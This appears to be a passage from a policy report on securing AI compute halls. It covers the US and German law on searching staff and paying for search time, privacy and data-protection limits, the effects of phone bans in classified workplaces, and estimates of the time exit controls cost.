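A compute hall does ban phones, but that is consistent with the ruling, under which an employer may limit the size and number of bags and make staff keep their belongings in lockers or break rooms. A hall that searches everyone would have a weaker case than Apple against paying staff for the time searches take, because its technicians couldn't avoid the search by leaving things at home. The ruling helps only staff entitled to hourly pay, who probably include many technicians but few researchers.

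In 2024 the same court considered a construction site where workers had to wait for a guard to look inside their vehicles before they could leave. It ruled that this time was also paid work, according to Proskauer's *California Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Compensable Hours Worked*. But employers don't have to pay for ordinary exit procedures, according to *Compensable 'hours worked' further defined by California Supreme Court* (Dunne, Riley and Kim, 2024). Tapping a badge at a door is probably an ordinary exit procedure, unlike a search of someone's pockets.

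### The settlement

After the 2020 ruling, the federal trial court held Apple liable in April 2021, according to Apple's notice to the employees. The company settled for $30,478,508.99. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement Agreement, as Amended* (2022) gives about $20.5 million of this to employees and $9 million to their lawyers.

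Apple initially omitted 203,557 shifts from its count, then added $569,959.60 for them, which is exactly $2.80 a shift. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, $2.80 would pay for about eight minutes. The settlement covered 14,683 employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple $30.5 Million Off-the-Clock Bag Search Settlement OK'd* (2022), so the average payment was about $1,400. By then, Apple no longer made employees clock out before the search.

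### The opposite answer under federal law

In *Integrity Staffing Solutions, Inc. v. Busk* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered a claim by workers who packed Amazon orders at warehouses in Nevada. At the end of each shift they emptied their pockets, took off their belts and walked through metal detectors. They said the screening took about 25 minutes a day, mostly because there were too few screeners and everyone finished at once.

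A 1947 law exempts employers from paying for activities before and after the main work, unless those activities are "integral and indispensable" to it. The justices held unanimously that an activity meets this test only if it is an intrinsic part of the job and the worker can't do the job without it. Sharpening knives in a meatpacking plant qualifies, but the screening didn't, because the company could have dropped it without preventing workers from packing orders.

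Technicians would probably fail if they argued that they should be paid for search time because searches are indispensable in a hall full of valuable secrets. The US Supreme Court relied partly on a 1951 government letter that treated even a search for matches on the way into a rocket-powder plant as unpaid time. Changing into site clothing without pockets would probably be unpaid too, since a technician can replace a drive just as well in ordinary clothes.

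The justices also rejected the argument that the company should pay because it could have shortened the wait. Federal law therefore gives an employer little financial reason to hire more guards, while California's rule requires the employer to pay staff for every minute they spend in the queue.

### Rulings in other states

States can give workers more protection than federal law does. The Nevada workers later revived their claims under state law, and in 2019 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Amazon's appeal, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

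Pennsylvania's highest court ruled 5–2 against Amazon in 2021. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Finds That Employers Must Pay For Time Spent*, any time an employer requires someone to be on its premises counts as work time under state law, with no exception for short periods.

The Connecticut Supreme Court reached the same result in February 2026 in *Del Rio v. Amazon.com Services, Inc* (2026). Amazon's warehouses had express lanes, where people with no belongings walked through a metal detector "without breaking stride". People with bags put them through an X-ray machine, which took an average of ten seconds in video footage from one warehouse. One worker recalled a 20-minute wait but agreed that this wasn't typical. Under the decision, Amazon owes wages even for the ten seconds. According to *Amazon Security Ruling Applies To Conn. Servers, Judge Told*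 (Steele, 2026), the federal appeals court that covers Connecticut has since adopted the decision.

The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2026 that the federal exemption doesn't apply to the state's minimum wage law. The law firm Quarles predicts a wave of lawsuits in its newsletter *Illinois Supreme Court Clears Path for Overtime Class Actions Involving Security Checkpoints*. In October 2026 a federal judge in Washington State let warehouse workers continue a claim against Target for time spent passing through checkpoints and walking to their departments (Riley, 2026, *Target Can't Nix Wash. Workers' Unpaid Walking Time Claims*).

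Other courts have sided with employers. Amazon didn't have to pay workers for time spent in security screenings in Oregon, according to SHRM, an association for human resources staff. Maryland's highest court decided in July 2025 that employers there may leave very small amounts of time unpaid (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Gets Boost With Maryland High Court De Minimis Ruling* (2025)). In October 2026 a federal judge ended the class action in that case but let a former employee's own claim continue (Morse, *Amazon Wins Bid To Decertify Md. Security Screening Class* (2026)).

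California may soon have a much larger case than Apple's. In November, *UPS Worker Urges Cert. Of 62K Class Over Security Checks* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that a former UPS worker wanted to represent 62,000 people over unpaid screenings during breaks.

Even the federal rule has limits. In October 2026 an appeals court ruled 2–1 that the grocery chain Lidl might owe wages to staff who had to arrive 15 minutes early and wait outside a locked store. National Law Review's *Off the Clock, On the Hook?* notes that the ruling only lets the claim proceed. An operator that orders technicians to arrive early for an entry search could face a similar claim, though the 2014 Supreme Court decision would give it a strong defense.

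### Who may search whom

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. In O'Connor v. Ortega (1987), the US Supreme Court decided that public employers don't need a warrant to search an employee's office for work-related reasons, as long as the search is reasonable. The amendment doesn't bind a private AI developer unless its guards are in effect acting for the government, for example by searching a suspect at the FBI's request.

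Private employers rely mainly on consent to search staff. Their site rules make searches a condition of entry, and in most states the company can dismiss someone who refuses. But consent doesn't allow guards to use force. A guard who locks a technician in a room until the technician agrees to a search could expose the company to a claim for false imprisonment.

Most states also let people sue over an intrusion into their private affairs that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. In K-Mart v. Trotti (1984), a Texas appeals court held that an employee could expect privacy in a store locker that she had secured with her own lock. The operator of a hall that stores everyone's phones should therefore supply the locks and tell staff in writing when it may open a locker.

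California's constitution goes further, because its right to privacy applies to private companies. Judges weigh the seriousness of the intrusion against the employer's reasons and consider whether a milder method would have worked. An operator could easily justify a metal detector at the exit of a hall, but a routine strip search would be very hard to defend. State law also forbids employers to record video in changing rooms without a court order, so an operator that issues pocketless clothing can't film people changing into it.

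### Searching a phone's contents

Apple's managers only needed to check a phone's serial number, which is much less intrusive than reading the messages or looking at the photographs on it. In Riley v. California (2014), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling doesn't bind private employers, but a judge hearing a privacy claim against one would probably take the same view of how much a phone reveals.

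A California statute also bars employers from requiring or asking staff to show them personal social media, which it defines to include photographs, text messages and email. It makes an exception for material that the employer reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct.

Guards therefore shouldn't scroll through someone's photographs just because they forgot to leave their phone in a locker. If a security camera shows a technician pointing a phone at a screen, the company can ask to see the pictures from that day. It is less clear whether the company could dismiss the technician just for refusing. Investigators shouldn't guess the passcode, because opening someone's phone without permission can be a crime.

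Sandia can confiscate and destroy a phone under government security rules, which a private developer can't assume apply to its own hall. The developer could instead ask the employee to let an independent examiner search the phone only for pictures of the hall, or report the matter to the police, who can apply for a warrant. An employer has much more freedom with devices it owns, provided it has told staff that it may inspect them.

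### Germany's works councils

In a German workplace with at least five employees, the staff can elect a works council to represent them. The council has a right of co-determination over rules of conduct at work, so the employer can't introduce such rules alone. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council has the same right over technical systems that can monitor staff, which would include most badge readers and cameras.

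Krause (2012), in *Mitbestimmung in sozialen Angelegenheiten II*, notes that the Federal Labor Court makes an exception for measures that the work requires, though some lawyers dispute it. According to the textbook *Datenschutz durch Mitbestimmung*, an employer also doesn't need the council's agreement for slips that record which equipment and access rights a person has received, which helps with tool control. The employer probably does need agreement if software tracks who took each tool and when.

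The leading case on exit searches involved a group of companies whose staff were stealing small products. GÖRG's *Gate checks* (2014), a law firm's summary, describes the companies' agreement with the works council. Guards searched people chosen by a random number generator, checking bags and the pockets of coats and jackets. Over a year they searched 86 people on 30 days and found stolen goods several times. Thefts that year came to about €250,000.

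The Federal Labor Court upheld the searches as proportionate. To be proportionate, a search must be suitable for its purpose, there must be no milder method that works equally well, and the employer's reason must be strong enough to justify the intrusion.

The ruling gives only limited support for searching everyone who leaves a hall. If 400 people leave a day for 250 days, 86 searches would cover fewer than one exit in a thousand. An AI developer could argue that a stolen model is worth far more than €250,000, and that walking through a detector is less intrusive than a guard checking coat pockets. The works council could reply that the developer has no record of thefts, and that encrypted drives and closed ports are less intrusive than searches. Both arguments are reasonable, and it is hard to predict which a court would accept.

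An employer that searches staff improperly may also be unable to use the evidence it finds. In 2013 the same court refused to let an employer use evidence from a secret search of an employee's locker, because the employer could have searched the locker with the employee present.

A hall operator may also need its vendors to reach agreements with their own works councils for visiting technicians. The Federal Labor Court held in 2004 that when a customer's site requires fingerprint checks, the technicians' own works council has a say in whether their employer may send them through the checks.

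### Data protection and X-rays

In the gate-check case, the agreement with the works council was enough to make the records of the searches lawful. Such an agreement may no longer be enough, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and in December 2024 the EU's highest court held that these agreements must also meet the GDPR's general requirements. Consent is a weak basis for collecting employees' data, because they depend on the employer for their pay and may not feel free to refuse.

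The Mint case suggested counting each worker's unexplained alarms. In Germany, a record that someone's hip implant sets off the detector is health data, which needs extra protection. The operator should keep as little of this data as possible and delete it on a fixed schedule.

The law also limits how employers monitor files on a network. *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2017), another decision of the Federal Labor Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), concerned rules that let software record and analyze each employee's work steps all day. The court found this a serious intrusion, even though the rules had the legal force of a works agreement. A developer that wanted to detect thefts as TSMC did would be safer logging only access to its most sensitive files.

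EU radiation rules require formal justification before anyone X-rays people for security, however small the dose. German law allows X-rays of people for non-medical purposes only where legislation provides for them, so an agreement with the works council probably wouldn't be enough to permit them. These restrictions don't cover millimeter-wave scanners, or X-raying a toolbox or a coat no one is wearing.

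### A lawful policy in each place

The table applies to a hall where staff leave their phones in lockers, walk through a detector on the way in and out, and sometimes have their bags and outer pockets searched by hand.

| Part of the policy | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and bags stay in lockers | Settled, subject to exceptions for disability | Lawful in principle, but the works council has a say |
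| Everyone walks through a detector | Lawful with clear notice | Needs the council's agreement, and daily screening of everyone is untested |
| Random searches of bags and outer pockets | Probably lawful if staff accepted the rule in advance | Upheld in 2013, where there were known thefts |
| Pay during the search | Settled for exits, and probably the same for entry | Best written into the agreement |
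| Reading a personal phone | Only in a specific investigation, and the effect of a refusal is unclear | Only on specific suspicion, and with the mildest method that works |
| X-raying people | Hard to justify under the right to privacy | Probably unlawful without specific legislation |

In California, the operator can avoid most disputes over pay by placing the time clocks outside the search area, so technicians clock in before the entry search and out after the exit search. The operator should state in the written policy what guards may touch, and guards should offer a private room for any search beyond outer pockets.

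In Germany, a developer should start with random selection by machine, since the court has already approved it, and argue separately for screening everyone. The agreement should state how many searches are allowed, who sees the results and when the operator deletes them. Negotiations can take months, especially if they go to the conciliation board, so they should begin while the hall is under construction.

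## Working without a phone: delay, workarounds and lapses

Staff of US classified facilities have worked under phone bans for years. Most published accounts of how the bans affect them are opinion or personal experience, and the one precise estimate of lost time comes from a company with a product to sell. Research on why employees stop following security rules is better, but it comes from ordinary offices.

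### Out of reach during the day

A recurring complaint is the difficulty of handling family and medical matters at work. ClearanceJobs' *IC Experts Agree That SCIF Life Needs to Change* (2022), which covered a panel discussion, reported that calls with a child's school and online medical appointments are harder to manage from a SCIF. INSA's *Reimagining the SCIF Life* (2023), an opinion paper from a membership organization for US intelligence work, called for staff to have email access to doctors, schools and daycare. Neither source counts missed urgent messages. INSA also noted that no study of remote work and work-life balance had focused on intelligence staff with clearances.

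Colleagues can also be hard to reach. John Kroger, a former Navy official, spent most of the day out of touch in Pentagon meetings. For anything urgent, a staff member who monitored his phone and email had to walk through the building to find him, according to Task & Purpose's *The Pentagon is a shrine to antiquated technology*. But Kroger blamed the lack of Wi-Fi and the poor cell signal, so lifting a phone ban wouldn't have solved his problem.

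Staff also leave the room to check their messages. *Smartphone Bans are Taking a Toll on the Federal Workforce* (Fong, 2019) described employees gathering in doorways and courtyards to use their phones, much as smokers do. Nobody seems to have published a count of these trips, but a compute hall could get one from its badge records.

### Where the 52 minutes come from

Fong also wrote that the average government worker loses 52 minutes of productive time a day without a smartphone, plus 50 minutes of personal time. Fong founded and runs Privoro, which sells phone-security hardware. The article ends by recommending hardware that blocks a phone's cameras and masks the sound around it.

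Privoro's infographic *Smartphone Bans Are Shackling the Federal Workforce* traces the 52 minutes to a 2016 survey by the consulting firm Frost & Sullivan. Neither Fong nor the infographic gives the sample size or the question people answered. Fong cites the same survey for a 28 percent loss of overall productivity, but 52 minutes is only 11 percent of an eight-hour day. The survey may have measured two different things, but there is no way to tell without the questions.

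The claim that four in ten millennials refuse to work where personal devices are banned comes from another 2016 survey, and survey answers are weak evidence of which jobs people turn down. The ATARC working group that wrote the 2024 paper included a Privoro representative, so the paper isn't independent support either. It quotes an Air Force officer who called the Pentagon a "communications black hole", and it lists better retention and less burnout among the benefits of allowing mobile devices, but it doesn't measure either.

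### Recruitment and retention

The larger surveys don't single out phones. ClearanceJobs asked people with clearances to name one thing they wanted to change about the national security workforce, and nearly 9,000 answered. The themes it reported included stability (mentioned by more than 1,100 people), pay (over 850), clearances or polygraph tests (over 600) and remote work (over 500), but not phone rules.

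That is some evidence that the ban isn't most people's biggest grievance. It doesn't show that the ban is harmless, because a rule could annoy everyone without being anyone's biggest grievance. The respondents also chose to answer, and people who had already left over the rules were less likely to be among them.

Hardison, Payne and colleagues, in *Building the Best Offensive and Defensive Cyber Workforce*, held 30 focus groups and interviews with the US Air Force's enlisted and civilian cyber staff. Retention came up as a concern in 77 percent of these sessions. The main reasons were competition from industry, red tape, other job dissatisfaction and being pulled away from technical work. Phone rules aren't listed separately, though some complaints about them could have been counted as red tape. Personnel records suggested that overall retention was not a problem, but the best people might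 be leaving at higher rates.

One SCIF manager told an INSA forum that it was very hard to attract people who could work from home, avoid clearance restrictions and earn much more elsewhere. If the manager is right, an employer that allowed phones would still have those three disadvantages.

Turnover at a single hall couldn't show whether a phone ban drives staff away. If 10 percent of 200 staff normally leave each year, an average of 20 people leave, and chance alone would often move that number by four or five. If the ban drove away four more people a year, the effect would be very hard to see. Asking people why they are leaving would reveal more.

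### Logging in without a phone

Many systems confirm a person's identity with a code from their phone. An authenticator app typically changes its code every 30 seconds, so a code read at a locker will usually expire before the person reaches their desk. Nobody appears to have measured how often this stops classified staff from working, but several workarounds exist.

FedTech (2023) lists government identity cards, fingerprint or face recognition, and backup codes. GovTEAMS's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) Troubleshooting*, an Australian government help page, says staff in secure locations can take a call on a desk phone instead. Login.gov's *Text/SMS or phone call* also offers calls to landlines, but the US service can't send codes to an extension or voicemail, so this fails in an office where every call goes through a switchboard. The page also warns that codes sent by text or call are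 extremely vulnerable to theft.

A smart card with a reader built into the workstation is probably the best choice for a compute hall. It works without a phone and, unlike many plug-in security keys, doesn't need an open USB port. Paper backup codes are less suitable because someone can easily copy them or carry them out.

### Why people stop complying

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organizations about why they did or didn't follow security rules. They concluded that people weigh the effort a rule demands against its benefits to themselves and their employer. In their account, people comply up to a point, after which compliance declines. Managers should therefore treat staff effort as a limited budget and spend it on the rules that matter most.

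In an invented example, a technician is willing to spend 15 minutes a day on security and already spends 12 getting in and out of the hall. A new form that takes five minutes would exceed that limit. The technician may fill in the form, because a manager will see it, and save time by skipping a tool count that nobody checks. Seventeen interviews can suggest that such a limit exists, but they can't show what it is.

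In a later study, *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analyzed 118 interviews of about 50 minutes each with employees of one multinational company in the United States and Britain. They call the measures that security-conscious staff invent when they think they can't follow the official ones "shadow security".

Of the 118 employees, 108 said they took active steps to keep information safe. But 53 said security measures had blocked their main work, 47 said the measures slowed it down, and 43 had turned to unapproved practices when a measure blocked them.

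Some of the workarounds would be serious in a compute hall. One employee copied files with an unencrypted USB stick and then deleted them from the stick, but deleted data can often be recovered. Thirteen mentioned people using a colleague's login because getting their own access took too long, and one described a new team member who waited about four months. If technicians in a hall shared logins, the records would show the wrong person's name after a theft.

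The company recruited volunteers through its newsletter and paid each about $40, so people with strong views on security may have been more likely to take part. But the interviewers didn't press anyone to admit breaking rules, so the counts could be too low. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also found that people broke rules that conflicted with productive work. The two sets of interviews probably overlap, so this finding shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

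None of these studies covered a phone ban or a classified site. Someone who could lose a security clearance may put up with far more inconvenience than an office worker who risks a reminder from IT. The Department of Energy found unapproved devices in its secure rooms, which shows that staff at classified sites break rules too, but not that inconvenience was the cause.

Harmless violations also make dangerous ones harder to recognize. If sensors find ten forgotten phones in a hall every month, an insider caught bringing one in deliberately can claim to have forgotten it too.

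### The hours spent at the door

Suppose a hall has 200 staff who each work 230 days a year. They cross the search line four times a day, when they arrive, leave for lunch, return and go home. If each crossing takes three minutes, including the locker and the queue, the total is 9,200 hours a year. That equals five full-time jobs, or $460,000 at $50 an hour. Each person spends 12 minutes a day on crossings, or 2.5 percent of an eight-hour shift.

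The table shows how the total changes. Six crossings allow for one extra trip a day to check messages.

| Crossings per person per day | One minute each | Three minutes each | Five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,533 hours | 4,600 hours | 7,667 hours |
| Four | 3,067 hours | 9,200 hours | 15,333 hours |
| Six | 4,600 hours | 13,800 hours | 23,000 hours |

Real search times vary even more. Bag checks at one Amazon warehouse in Connecticut took ten seconds on average, while Apple's store employees said they often waited as long as 15 minutes. With the same 200 people each crossing four times a day, those times would add up to about 500 and 46,000 hours a year.

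Queues account for much of the difference. If 100 people finish a shift together and one lane takes 15 seconds per person, the last of them waits about 25 minutes and the average wait is about 12. If they finish in four groups of 25, ten minutes apart, the average falls to about three minutes without more guards. A lunchroom inside the search line would save more, because it would halve the number of crossings for everyone who used it. It would also keep people away from their phones all day.

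### Lockers, message desks and alarms

There is little evidence on what gets people to follow a rule again. In interviews by Kirlappos and colleagues, 19 people said they behaved securely because it took little effort or fitted in with something they already did. Twenty credited their colleagues, and one of them had learned to lock the computer because a teammate turned the screen upside down whenever someone forgot. Another 21 mentioned past security incidents. These are people's own explanations, and the researchers didn't compare behavior before and after a change.

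*Human aspects of cyber security* (2018), a journal article on behavior change, argues that people are much more likely to act securely when the secure choice is the default and the insecure one takes more effort. Lockers on the direct route to the door fit this argument. INSA wants phone lockers to stay accessible during breaks.

INSA proposes soundproof phone booths and zones inside the building where people can use their phones. These suit an office building better than a compute hall, since someone in a booth next to the racks could read out a key over the phone. A message desk at the entrance would be safer. Families could call one number at any hour, and a guard would pass urgent messages in.

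The desk might also save time, because some people go out to their phones only to check that nothing has happened. If 100 of the 200 staff each made one fewer six-minute round trip a day, they would save 2,300 hours a year, which is more than one full-time job. It is unknown whether people would trust the desk enough to stop checking. An operator could make test calls and publish how long the messages took to arrive.

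To keep people from carrying in forgotten phones, the Department of Energy recommends more noticeable signs, refresher training and automatic alerts before people enter. It calls the employee's own check "the last defense" but gives no results for these measures. ClearanceJobs reports that many SCIF workers already pat their pockets and wrists before going in, a habit some call the "SCIF macarena". It warns that mistakes happen when the routine changes, for example when someone uses a different entrance. An alarm that detects a phone just before the search line would help most on those days, if people could return to the locker without being punished.

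An operator could test such an alarm by switching it on in alternate weeks and comparing how many phones the sensors inside the hall detect. If the sensors normally detect ten phones a month and the alarm halves that, the test would have to run for about ten months to have a good chance of showing the effect.

### Agreement on the cost, disagreement on the worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that measures that put a heavy burden on productivity, collaboration and company culture were very controversial among the experts they consulted for RAND. Most experts on both sides accepted that strong security was necessary and would be burdensome, but they disagreed over whether the protection justified the burden on a particular company.

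One likely reason is that queuing time is easy to measure, while the benefit depends on how much a secret is worth and who might try to steal it. If the hall's door controls cost $460,000 a year in staff time and a theft would cost the company $100 million, the controls break even if they cut the annual chance of theft by about half a percentage point. If a theft would cost $10 million, the cut has to be almost five points. Two experts could therefore agree on the 9,200 hours but disagree about whether the controls are worthwhile.

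The agreement on costs is also weak because the people whose work the rules would slow down had little say in it. RAND's breakdown of its participants lists only one with expertise in AI research, and most of the others worked in security. Nobody measured how much time the rules would take.

### Researchers and technicians

RAND's level 4 for insights allows researchers to work remotely only from approved, fixed locations, and level 5 prohibits remote work on the protected insights. At either level, a researcher who now works from home would lose far more than 12 minutes a day, much of it commuting time that does not appear in the employer's accounts.

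A developer can lessen this by separating the most sensitive work from the rest. *Moving to the Unclassified* (Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues, 2018) examines seven federal agencies that did some work outside government facilities, and draws on interviews with staff at a US intelligence agency that analyzes maps and satellite images. It lists better recruitment and retention among the advantages of remote work. AI researchers could read published papers and write general code at home, and go to a secure office only to work on the most sensitive methods.

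That office could also be close to where they live. In *The Solitary Intelligence Officer*, Mohr (2025) describes three years as an analyst at a secure site in Colorado while the rest of the team was in Washington, DC. Mohr considers the arrangement a success, but this is one person's account, and Mohr chose to work that way. Each extra office would need its own lockers, guards and searches.

Technicians have no such option, because they have to be where the broken server is. They may need a phone less for work, since the operator can give them site-owned tablets for manuals and repair tickets. But many work nights or weekends, when it is harder to find someone else to answer a call from a sick parent or a babysitter. The message desk therefore needs staff on every shift, and technicians' families should have its phone number before the first day of work.
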